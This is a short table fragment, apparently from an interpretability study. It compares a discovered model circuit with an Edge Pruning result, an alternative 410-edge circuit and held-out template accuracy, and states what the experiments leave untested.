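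| Other methods | Edge Pruning finds a 300-edge circuit with 98% accuracy and an overlap of 0.21 with this one. |
| Search for alternatives | Without the 140 most stable edges, the search finds a 410-edge circuit with 94% accuracy. This circuit is therefore not unique. |
| New templates | Accuracy on five templates not used in the search ranges from 71% to 96%. |
| Not established | The experiments do not test whether the intact model uses these edges in the same way, or whether removing them would stop the behaviour on other templates. |
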